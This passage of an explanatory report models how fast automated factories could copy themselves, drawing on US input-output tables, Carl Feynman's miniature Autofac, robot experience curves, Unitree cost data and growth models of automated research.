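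He uses tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and a computer program chooses the mix of methods that gives the fastest growth. Each method comes with the surrounding economy of its year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also needs construction and law firms from 1972. Of the 398 sectors in the 2017 tables, 97 make goods that he can compare with at least one earlier year. The program mostly picks the oldest methods for heavy materials, where firms have since added the most capital, and 1987 methods for machinery.

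The comparison is most reliable for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Growth reaches 1.12 a year with only these goods and without the costs of human presence. It reaches 1.69 to 1.84 with all 97 goods, better management and cheaper equipment. Binder leaves out the separate adjustment for cheap labour here because old methods already use more labour.

| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
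|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 a year | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without the costs of human presence | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Old and new methods for the most comparable goods, without the costs of human presence | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Old and new methods for all 97 goods, with better management and cheaper equipment, and without the costs of human presence | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

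The fastest rates are the least certain. For many machines, Binder can compare years only by the value of shipments after inflation, which may miss changes in what the machines can do. A lathe from 1987 may be cheap because it can't make the parts that a modern robot needs. The 1947 figures also rely on 1963 data for the types of equipment each industry owned. The results are also surprisingly sensitive to forestry. Binder assumes that wood comes from existing forests with a 90-day production cycle, and lengthening that cycle to a year changes the results by 0.15 to 0.45.

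Some of the equipment that factories have added since 1947 presumably controls pollution, which would bother people living nearby even if it didn't affect robots. On the other hand, the method may miss savings because it makes each plant use only one year's methods, whereas an engineer could combine a 1947 furnace with 2017 sensors.

The first few changes are enough to support the lower end of Binder's range. A rate of 1 a year requires only removing human-presence costs and a modest gain from one other change, while a rate near 2 requires almost every uncertain estimate to turn out well. None of the rates allows for consumption, and Binder hasn't recalculated how the new methods would affect the depletion of oil and minerals.

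### Which costs matter most

Cheaper robots would do little to speed up growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the growth rate is 0.79 a year when labour is priced and 0.85 when it is free, a difference that shortens each doubling by only about three weeks.

While robots and the computers that control them are still expensive, design work that lowered their cost would help a great deal. But once a robot costs about as much as a car, halving its price again is less useful than reducing the cost of the factory it works in.

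Free energy would help more. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from a higher growth rate, 1.15, because he removes the costs of human presence and apparently leaves out delays. Setting all energy costs to zero raises this to about 1.5 and shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth.

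He also calculates a payback time for each sector, which is how long its buildings and equipment would take to produce enough to replace themselves, including everything the sector buys through its supply chain. The economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by the longest of these times.

| Sector | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
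| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's energy mix, no sector comes close to limiting growth on its own. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, but even it would allow a growth rate of 9 a year if everything else were free. The whole economy could grow at only 1.15 a year because it has to copy all of its sectors at once. A breakthrough in one type of machine would therefore have a limited effect, and large gains would require better designs in many industries.

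When Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels, the whole economy grows at only 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months, even without the costs of human presence. Power generation alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, so improvements elsewhere in the factory could not bring the doubling time below 13 months unless solar power itself needed less equipment to build. Binder's estimate of four to eight months therefore depends on either continued use of fossil fuels or much better solar panels. In an economy that gives up fossil fuels, the power supply would be the most valuable thing for AI to redesign first.

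### Building everything smaller

Binder keeps machines at their present size. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), by the engineer Carl Feynman, proposes shrinking them as the main way to make them copy themselves faster. It describes an "Autofac", a metal shed of about one cubic metre that weighs 50 kg. The shed contains a robot 30 cm tall, a milling machine, a lathe, an oven and other tools, all about one-fifth of normal size. Most of its software runs in a distant data centre. The Autofac would build another Autofac from 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

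If a machine is built at one-fifth scale and its tools move at the same speed, each movement takes one-fifth of the time because the distance is one-fifth as long. Each cut is also one-fifth as wide and one-fifth as deep, so the machine removes metal at 1/25 of the full-sized rate. But it weighs only 1/125 as much, so it can process its own weight in metal five times as fast. Its stiffness and accuracy stay the same in proportion to its size.

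Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a full-sized shop. He took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, and a professional machinist agreed with the result. He then assumes that the Autofac works around the clock, which makes it four times as fast as a person, but is clumsy, which doubles the time:

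1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Ten doublings would take a year and produce about a thousand Autofacs, and thirty would take three years and produce a billion. Autofacs could also build larger versions of themselves to make larger products. Since copying time rises with size, the fastest plan is to multiply at the smallest scale and build the large machines at the end.

In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman had already proposed a machine shop that would build a copy of itself at a quarter of the size, which would then build a still smaller one, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He wanted to reach the scale of atoms, whereas Carl Feynman wants to shorten the copying time.

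Some processes don't shrink well. In a small machine, electric motors have to be larger relative to the rest of the machine, and a small oven loses heat too quickly. Small batches of molten steel also lose heat too quickly, and Carl Feynman guesses that a mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One mill of that size could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so needing a mill that big wouldn't stop them from multiplying, but someone would have to build a large plant by ordinary methods.

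The more serious problem is that the Autofac can't make its own chips, cameras or motor controllers. Feynman expects its inputs by weight to be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics. Commenters on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* objected that weight is the wrong measure, because most of the effort goes into that last 2%. A billion Autofacs would need a billion sets of these parts from conventional factories, which is the closure problem again.

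Another commenter questioned Feynman's simplifications to keep the design small. Industry uses carbide cutting tools and plastic casings because they are cheaper than the steel parts the Autofac would use. Feynman replied that his goal is the shortest copying time, and that the machine only has to produce more value than it consumes. This defence is reasonable because a machine that wastes money can still copy itself quickly, but it doesn't help with the electronics.

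Precision is a smaller obstacle. When a commenter asked whether each generation of Autofacs would be less accurate than the last, Feynman replied that toolmakers learned to make precise tools from cruder ones between 1750 and 1840. Each generation would have to repeat some of that work.

Electricity would be harder to provide. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, so making one copy in five weeks takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours. A billion of them would use 3 terawatts, nearly as much as the world generates today. Feynman suggests that groups of Autofacs could build large wind turbines, but he hasn't worked out what tools and materials they would need.

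Nobody has built an Autofac, and engineers have done little research on such machines. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* partly attributes the lack of research to a "giggle factor", since experience suggests that a factory has to be much bigger than its product. The institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* adds that most existing robotic workcells are more complex than the things they make. The five-week estimate is for a machine shop that buys its hardest parts and its power from someone else, so it isn't comparable with Binder's estimates for a whole economy, in which machinery is only about a sixth of output. Smaller machine tools could still remove one bottleneck, and engineers could test the idea cheaply.

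### What AI contributes now

So far, AI has helped robotics most visibly by controlling machines that people designed. According to Binder, large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating robots remotely, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program each movement in advance.

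Better control can also lead to simpler designs. An AI system that uses visual feedback can work with a less precise machine, and the robot doesn't need to hold tools made for human hands. Binder suggests mounting the tool directly on the arm, just as programming agents work without a keyboard. This would save the cost of a complicated hand, but only on jobs that need few different tools.

Prices give some idea of how cheap robots have become, but not of how much AI contributed to their designs. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500. Tesla's reported target for its full-sized Optimus is $20,000. Binder's assumed cost of $30,000 is higher than both, but it is for a robot that can do a worker's job around the clock, which neither company's robot can yet do.

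The last few tasks in a factory can be hard to automate. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* described a former employer that had tried for more than a decade to automate its machining completely. Robots loaded the machine tools, cleaned the parts and measured them, and runs of six hours or more without human help were common. But no robot could reliably replace worn cutting tips or clear away tangled metal shavings. This is one person's account from 2024, but the problem matters for doubling times because if every machining cell needs a visit from a worker every six hours, doubling the number of cells also doubles the number of visits.

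Plans for robots that build robots face the same difficulty. Feynman thinks the first self-reproducing system may come from humanoids that gradually replace the workers who assemble them. Another commenter thought Tesla was the company most likely to do it and cited its slogan, "the machine that makes the machine", but the slogan is only evidence of what Tesla hopes to do.

In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether better AI would be enough to make humanoid robots useful. Cotra argues that humanoids are of little use today mainly because of their limited intelligence. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, and that they break down too often. A robot would be uneconomical if a motor in its elbow wore out every week. Lee also says that a simpler, more durable machine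 can often do 90% of a task if a person brings it the parts.

Rapid growth makes Lee's point about repairs less important. The formula that favours flimsy machines also applies to robots. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, a robot that wears out at 20% a year costs about its full price each year. One that lasts six months on average costs 2.8 times its price each year, which would slow growth somewhat. One that lasts a week costs 53 times its price, which no factory could afford. Robots would therefore need to work for months without major repairs, but not for the decades that Lee expects from a human body.

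Knowledge about production may be harder to obtain than better robot bodies. Lee notes that chip factories depend on thousands of people who know which settings each machine needs, and that much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error. An AI system could use the knowledge to redesign a process as well as to run it. A system that lacked this knowledge might remove a step that looks unnecessary and ruin a batch of chips.

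AI already helps with engineering design on paper. Claude estimated how far designers could simplify equipment, and it helped Binder design a solar power system meant to reproduce quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more engineering studies of what an economy with abundant AI could build, and cites this design as the only known public example. Nobody has built the system or measured how long it would take to reproduce.

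## How much does experience in production shorten the next doubling?

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If the same happened when automated factories made their own equipment, each doubling of production would shorten the next. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. The evidence fits the high end of that range, or even more doublings, better than the low end.

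### A simple feedback model

Let n be the number of times the stock of robots and other capital has to double before its growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar don't write down an equation, but their assumption implies a simple one:

g = g0 × (Q/Q0)^(1/n)

Here Q is the present stock, Q0 the stock at the start and g0 the growth rate at the start. If n is 3, the stock has to grow eightfold for the growth rate to double. Since the stock grows by gQ a year, its size after t years is

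Q = Q0 / (1 − g0t/n)^n

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero when t = n/g0. At that moment the stock becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a blow-up. These are the results for a g0 of 0.693, which means a doubling time of one year at the start:

| n | How much shorter each doubling is than the last | Growth in the stock before it doubles monthly | Time until it doubles monthly | Time until the blow-up |
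|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12-fold | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 21% | 1,728-fold | 4.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 13% | about 249,000-fold | 6.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 10 | 7% | about 62 billion-fold | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

With a doubling time of two years at the start, all the times in the last two columns would be twice as long.

The blow-up only marks where the model fails. With an n of 3, the stock goes from doubling monthly to being infinite in about four months. Well before that, new factories would take longer to build than the model allows, or there wouldn't be enough energy to run them. It is more informative to look at how much industry must grow to reach monthly doublings. It has to become only 12 times as large if n is 1, but 62 billion times as large if n is 10. That much industry couldn't fit on Earth, so experience alone could never lead to monthly doublings if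 n is 10.

### Experience curves

In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the number ever made. This regularity is now known as Wright's law, or the experience curve:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

The constant a sets the level of costs and b sets how fast they fall. Costs halve after 1/b doublings. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of equipment doubles the growth rate, which gives n = 1/b. If costs fall by 50% per doubling, n is 1, and if they fall by 20%, n is about 3.

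Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they look at other industries. Most of their figures come from the supplement to *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), a study of 62 technologies.

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 50–7% |
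| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 | 50–24% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 29–7% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 29–13% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

They also list values of 3 for the whole economy, 2 to 10 for farming and 0.2 for computer chips, but those come from work by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on research effort, a different input from production. Without those values, the case for the range of 1 to 5 is weaker. The range also leaves out the slower half of the results for chemicals and energy, both of which an industrial explosion would need in large amounts.

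Wright's law also depends on cumulative production, while the feedback model uses the existing stock. The two are almost the same for a new product, but they differ for an old one because people have already made and scrapped many earlier machines. Suppose a country has 100 lathes and has made 300 in its history. Building another 100 doubles the stock but increases cumulative production by only a third, so the first doubling produces less learning than the model assumes. After several doublings, the earlier lathes make little difference. In total, learning lags the model by about 1.6 doublings, which is modest, but the lag comes at the start, when doublings take longest.

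### What robot prices show

ARK Invest's curve for robots is the steepest in the table apart from the best cases in chemicals and hardware, and the evidence for it is weak. In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, an article for ARK that he updated in 2019, Korus (2017) estimates that costs fall by roughly 50% per doubling, but he doesn't publish the underlying data. He predicted that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025, and that yearly sales would reach 3.4 million.

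Actual sales in 2025 were just over 600,000. The IFR's forecast, as I-Connect007 reported it, was much closer, at 575,000. Compared with what Korus expected, either cheaper robots attracted far fewer buyers or robots didn't become as cheap. The shortfall doesn't disprove the curve, because Wright's law predicts a smaller fall in price when factories make fewer robots.

The few published prices suggest that robot prices fell quickly, but more slowly than ARK's curve. The accounting firm EY quotes ARK's average robot price as $47,000 in 2011 and $23,000 in 2022. The world's stock of robots has recently doubled every six or seven years. If it doubled at that rate throughout the period, the price halved over 1.6 to 1.8 doublings of the stock.

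Most of that fall seems to have come early. Korus expected a 50–60% drop to $11,000, so the price when he wrote must have been $22,000–27,500, close to the 2022 figure. Deloitte projects that yearly shipments could reach one million in 2030 and bring in $21 billion, almost twice 2024 revenue. Those numbers imply an average price of about $20,000 in 2024 and no fall by 2030. If the price fell from $22,000–27,500 to $20,000 while the stock roughly doubled, n is between 2 and 7. Even this wide range is uncertain, because Deloitte and ARK may well define the price differently.

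The price of an arm is also only a small part of what a factory pays. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy puts the average cost of deploying an industrial robot at $130,000, based on more than 20 case studies. If the arm costs $23,000 of that, halving its price lowers the total by only 9%. ARK Invest itself has used very different figures. Its article *Could Deep Learning Grow the Robotics Market Ten-Fold (or More)?* forecasts that the cost of an industrial robot will halve to roughly $100,000. The same article cites an estimate from the manufacturer ABB that setting up a robot accounts for a third of the total cost of owning one. AI could remove much of that setup cost, but the saving would be one-time.

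Prices also don't reflect improvements in the robots. *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) studied industrial robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. According to Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, quality-adjusted prices fell by around 80% over that period, which is equivalent to halving every six years. That pace may not have lasted. *Measuring Robot Quality*, a study of Japanese robots from 1990 to 2018, found that quality improved significantly more slowly towards the end of those years.

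Data on walking robots are newer and more detailed. The best come from a share prospectus, Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), which gives the company's sales, revenue and production costs. Dividing by the number of robots sold gives these averages:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price of a humanoid (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average cost of a humanoid (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
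| Quadrupeds sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price of a quadruped (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average cost of a quadruped (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |

During 2025, cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 to 5,632, or 3.8 doublings, while the average cost fell by 23%. At that rate, it would take about ten doublings to halve the cost. The price of a humanoid fell by 72% in two years, but price is a worse guide than cost because the 2023 figure is for five early robots that Unitree sold at a very high margin.

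For quadrupeds the figure is about four. This counts the 2,403 that Unitree sold in 2022, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Including sales from before 2022 would lower it slightly.

Even this fall in costs comes partly from selling smaller robots. Unitree attributes some of the fall in its average humanoid price to the medium-sized G1, which costs less to make than the earlier, full-sized H1. In 2025 it added the R1 Air, which starts at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), roughly a third of the G1's starting price, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. The cost of building the same robot has therefore probably fallen less than the average cost. But newer models can do more, and average costs don't reflect that.

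Davidson and Hadshar quote a more favourable estimate from Goldman Sachs, that the cost of robots is falling by 40% a year and so halving every 1.4 years. If this estimate describes humanoids, whose yearly output has doubled about every six months, n is just under 3. Goldman's earlier forecast that costs would fall by 15–20% a year would make n between six and nine.

### Does making more cause the fall in cost?

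An experience curve shows that costs fall while production grows. The feedback model relies on the stronger assumption that costs would fall faster if production grew faster.

Nagy and colleagues compared several rules for predicting costs, using data on 62 technologies. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of figures for production and for inflation-adjusted costs or prices. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year and checked its predictions for later years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, did almost as well.

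Production usually grows exponentially, which makes it hard to tell whether costs fall with production or just with time. Suppose a product's output doubles every two years and its cost halves every six. The data fit an experience curve with an n of 3, meaning that cost halves with every three doublings of cumulative production, but they fit equally well if cost halves every six years regardless of production. The two explanations make different predictions only when production speeds up. Starting from a one-year doubling time, an economy would reach monthly doublings in four years if n were 3, but would take more than 21 years if costs kept halving every six years regardless of production. If production caused half of the historical fall in cost, n would be 6.

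Nagy and colleagues write that their database doesn't contain enough cases of unusual growth to settle the matter. They also tried a rule that gave time and production separate effects, but dropped it because it predicted badly, though it fitted past data well. They suspect that Wright's law would predict better over longer periods, since information technology has improved at an accelerating rate. Wartime shipbuilding, where output jumped within months, is a more direct test.

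In these data, the passage of time stands in for other causes of falling costs, such as research and cheaper parts from other industries. AI might speed those up too, but they wouldn't follow automatically from having more robots.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when its price falls. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) compared price changes across types of robot, such as those for welding and assembly, in Japanese data from 1978 to 2017, and found that falling prices led industries to use more robots. If cheaper computer chips lower the price of a robot and sales then rise, the result looks like an experience curve even if the robot makers have learned nothing. Some of the measured effect of production is therefore buyers responding to lower prices, so the true n is higher than the measured one.

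Some of the fall in costs comes from economies of scale, because large plants often produce each unit more cheaply than small ones. In tests by Nagy and colleagues, a rule based only on yearly output forecast costs slightly less accurately than Wright's law over short periods. They conclude that both scale and learning are probably important. Scale would lower costs in an automated economy until its plants reached their most efficient size. After that, growth would mean building more plants of that size, and only learning would lower costs further.

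### Money costs and machine time

A fall in production cost may not speed up the growth of automated factories. Suppose a machine costs $100 to make, of which $60 goes to wages and $40 to the use of other machines. After several doublings of production, the maker needs far fewer workers, so wages fall to $10 and the total cost to $50, which an experience curve would show as a halving. But each new machine still takes as much machine time to make as before, so a fully automated factory, where labour is almost free, would grow no faster.

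Binder finds that the self-reproduction rate of US industry fell between 1947 and 2017, which suggests that much past learning was of this kind. If experience had shortened reproduction times as the feedback model assumes, the rate should have risen.

Once labour is cheap, firms would have a strong incentive to save machinery and materials instead. No one knows how quickly they could do so, because no industry has had such a strong incentive before, and labour may have been the easiest cost to reduce.

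According to Unitree's accounts, direct labour made up only 8% of the cost of its products in 2025, while parts and materials made up 82%, up from 73% the year before. Most further savings must therefore come from its suppliers. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) reports that at an online event for investors, chief executive Wang Xingxing credited lower costs partly to making key components in-house and partly to a stronger bargaining position with suppliers. Making a better motor in-house can save real resources, whereas a supplier's discount lowers Unitree's costs without reducing the equipment needed to make the part.

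### From a few doublings to thirty

In their appendix, Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate the curves far beyond the data. They start with a one-year doubling time and fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made, then let that total grow a billionfold, or about thirty doublings, to the most they think sunlight on Earth could power. The doubling time falls to a few days if n is 5, a few hours if n is 3, and less than a second if n is 1. They use these results only to argue that growth could reach doubling times of days or weeks before it reaches its limit.

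At an n of 3, thirty doublings would make everything a thousand times cheaper. A $20,000 robot would cost $20, so the metal and electricity that go into it would have to become far cheaper too. According to Korus, Boston Consulting Group expected the cost of such inputs to stop robot prices from falling further. Korus replied that 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75%, but that is only two of the ten halvings needed for a thousandfold fall.

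The calculation also combines two starting points that don't belong together. Humanoids are rare enough to multiply a billionfold, but the one-year doubling time is an estimate for manufacturing capital as a whole, which is already enormous. Davidson and Hadshar themselves think world energy use has room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If energy use rises in step with capital, industry as a whole can double only 10 to 13 times. Starting from one year, the doubling time would then fall to these levels:

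| n | After 1,000-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 weeks | 17 days |
| 5 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 months |

An extrapolation over 10 to 13 doublings is much easier to defend than one over 30, because the longer records cover a similar number. Solar panel production was doubling roughly every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote, and one of their solar series runs for 32 years, which is nearly 11 doublings at that pace.

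Forecasts that far ahead are still poor. Nagy and colleagues used that series, which ends in 2009, to predict that household solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. That forecast also covers two decades, long enough for engineers to study each generation of equipment before designing the next. In the feedback model, however, 13 doublings with an n of 5 take about six years, so builders would often have to start new factories before they had learned much from the last ones.

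### When one part improves slowly

A single n for the whole economy hides differences between its parts. Suppose a system takes a year to double at first. Half of that time goes into making robots and machines, for which n is 1, and half into power stations and buildings, for which n is 10. After d doublings, the doubling time in years is

0.5 × 2^(−d) + 0.5 × 2^(−d/10)

After ten doublings, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.25, so the system doubles every three months. If n were 1 for everything, it would double in under nine hours. The growth rate has risen fourfold in ten doublings, as it would if n were 5 throughout, and from then on it rises only as fast as the slow part improves. If power stations and buildings never improved, the doubling time could never fall below six months, however cheap the robots became.

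Planners could avoid some of this by replacing technologies that improve slowly. Nagy and colleagues expected no fall in the cost of electricity from coal but a large one for solar power, so an economy could keep lowering its electricity costs by switching from coal to solar. Switching helps only if the alternative is already good enough, and switching to today's solar panels would slow growth at first.

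The experience curve for robots is one of the less important ones because robot manufacturing would be a tiny part of Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would be the largest of the sectors he lists, but Davidson and Hadshar's table has no curve for it.

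## What does AI research effort add?

Experience curves treat better technology as a by-product of making things. Companies also pay researchers to look for improvements. Under full automation, AI systems would do that research, and robots would build the prototypes and run the tests. A larger stock of machines could then support more research as well as more production. Based on evidence from past research, the growth rate would double after the stock had doubled roughly four or five times. AI might also sharply increase research before robots are plentiful, depending on how much of the work has to wait for physical tests.

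### A model of research and production

Let A be the level of technology, R the research effort and K the stock of machines and other physical capital. Leaving out constants that only set the units, technology and capital grow at these yearly rates:

A′/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

K′/K = A

The first equation is standard in the economics of growth, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to AI research. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the effort makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 3 and λ is 1, each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much effort.

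The second equation is Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that machines multiply twice as fast when they are twice as easy to build. To complete the loop, this report assumes that a fixed share of all machines does research, so R grows in proportion to K. The calculation that combines these equations is original to this report.

Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives the percentage rise in technology for each 1% rise in capital:

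K^λ / A^(1+β)

If technology lags behind capital, this ratio is high and technology catches up. If technology runs ahead, the ratio is low and capital catches up. The ratio therefore settles at a constant value, which means that

growth rate = A ∝ K^(λ/(1+β))

The exponent is positive whenever λ is positive, so each doubling of the stock takes less time than the last, even if research has very low returns. The growth rate doubles after every (1+β)/λ doublings of the stock, and this number is n in the feedback model for experience.

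If λ is 1 and β is 3, n is 4 and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, an economy that started with Binder's doubling time of roughly a year would be doubling every nine weeks. It would reach monthly doublings in 5.3 years, but by then it would have grown about 20,000-fold, more than Davidson and Hadshar think the world's energy supply could support.

### How quickly ideas become harder to find

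The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of technology with the number of researchers producing it. The paper found that doubling the density of components on computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to the working-paper version.

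Chips nevertheless have the lowest β in the study. Their research productivity falls by 7% a year while the technology improves by 35% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. Productivity in the whole economy grows by only about 1.5% a year, while research productivity falls by about 5%, so β is above 3. These are the working paper's estimates, with the n that each implies if λ is 1:

| Field | β | n |
|---|---|---|
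| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Listed US companies | 0.9–1.8 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Crop yields, except one measure for cotton | 2.5–7.2 | 3.5–8.2 |

The company figures are the weakest of these because they rely on growth in sales, employment or market value as a sign of new ideas, and they leave out decades in which a company shrank. The published version puts β for the whole economy nearer to 3, which gives an n of 4.

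All these estimates assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). The historical record only shows how fast effort and technology each grew. Those growth rates determine only the ratio β/λ, which is about 3 for the whole economy. If λ is 0.5 instead, β is 1.5 and n rises from 4 to 5, so even heavy duplication makes a modest difference to the long-run acceleration.

Bloom and colleagues' figures can't be compared directly with the experience curves in Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought, because research effort and production can grow at different speeds. If productivity rises 1.5% a year, production 3% and research effort 4.5%, then productivity doubles once in the time production doubles twice and research effort doubles three times. Adding the effects of research and experience would count some improvements twice, since engineers learn partly from running factories.

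According to the note, using the research figures requires total research to double whenever the number of robots doubles. This is roughly true under steady growth, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, it also leaves less time for research. With a β of 3 and a λ of 1, total research grows by only 68% each time the number of robots doubles. This is why n is 4 in the model and 3 in Davidson and Hadshar's table.

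It is unclear whether a β of 3 suits self-reproducing factories. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell pointed out that modern growth consists mainly of new and better kinds of goods, while self-reproduction means making more copies of the same things. He also described work by James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that ideas haven't become harder to find. They say companies increasingly spend on research that takes customers from rivals without adding much to total output. A planned industrial expansion could avoid some of that waste, which would make β lower than 3.

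There is also reason to be more pessimistic, because Binder's historical figures suggest that past research mostly saved labour and did not shorten doubling times. To shorten them, research would now have to concentrate on saving machinery and materials, and nobody has estimated β for that kind of research.

### Why software alone needs higher returns

An acceleration driven only by AI software would have to meet a stricter condition. Suppose the number of computer chips is fixed, and AI systems do all the research on making AI better. Software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort, so R grows in step with A. The first equation becomes

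A′/A = A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up only if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Researchers call this ratio r, or the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles. With the economy-wide figure, r is about one-third. With returns that low, software progress would slow down, but robots that build robots would still multiply faster and faster.

The difference arises because factories can copy themselves. Twice as many machines can build twice as many machines without any new ideas, and better designs add to that growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, make this argument for robots that build chip factories. They estimate about an 80% chance that this loop accelerates on its own, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. One of their reservations is that scarce natural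 resources might become increasingly hard to extract.

For software, they put the chance at about 50%. Their preferred estimate of r is 1.2, but their range is 0.4 to 3.6. For chip design, which depends on research but not on building more factories, they suggest an r of about 4 and a 65% chance. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly find that automated production robustly raises growth, while automated research has a more ambiguous effect.

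Recent data do not settle the question about software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, but this gain is rising.

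Their estimate leaves out research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (2026) finds that the efficiency with which AI systems use experiments doubles with every 4.6 points on the same index. When the paper used this figure in an existing forecasting model in place of about 8 points, the share of simulations in which better taste alone was enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. So the software threshold may be within reach, but factories' doubling times could shorten even if AI software stopped improving, as long as existing systems could still find better designs.

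Progress in different sectors can also be mutually reinforcing, since better chips help to design better robots and higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates these feedbacks between sectors. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated elsewhere, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. The simulation follows trends in AI, so it is weak evidence about how fast steel or construction could improve.

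### When machines need something they cannot make

Robots can't build more land. Suppose that output depends on capital and on a fixed input such as land, and that land has a share φ in production. If φ is 0.1, doubling the machines without better technology raises output by only 87%. The growth of capital becomes

K′/K = A × K^(−φ)

The same steps as before give

growth rate ∝ K^((λ−φβ)/(1+β))

The growth rate now rises only if λ/β is greater than φ. Positive returns to research are no longer enough, because technology has to improve faster than the shortage of land gets worse. The condition is still easier to meet than the one for software alone, since φ is less than 1. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, the results are:

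| Share of the fixed input (φ) | Doublings of capital before the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 40 |
| Above 0.33 | Never: growth slows down |

A small fixed share has little effect on acceleration, but a fifth would already make acceleration too slow to matter before industry reached physical limits. Duplicated research doesn't change the cut-off of one-third, which depends only on the ratio λ/β.

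The calculation also assumes that the share φ stays constant. If machines are a poor substitute for land, φ rises as land becomes scarcer relative to machines, and growth eventually slows whatever the returns to research. Engineers could delay this by using less land, for example by building upwards or moving solar panels out to sea. Any other input that can't expand with the machines would have the same effect, including tasks that people insist on doing themselves.

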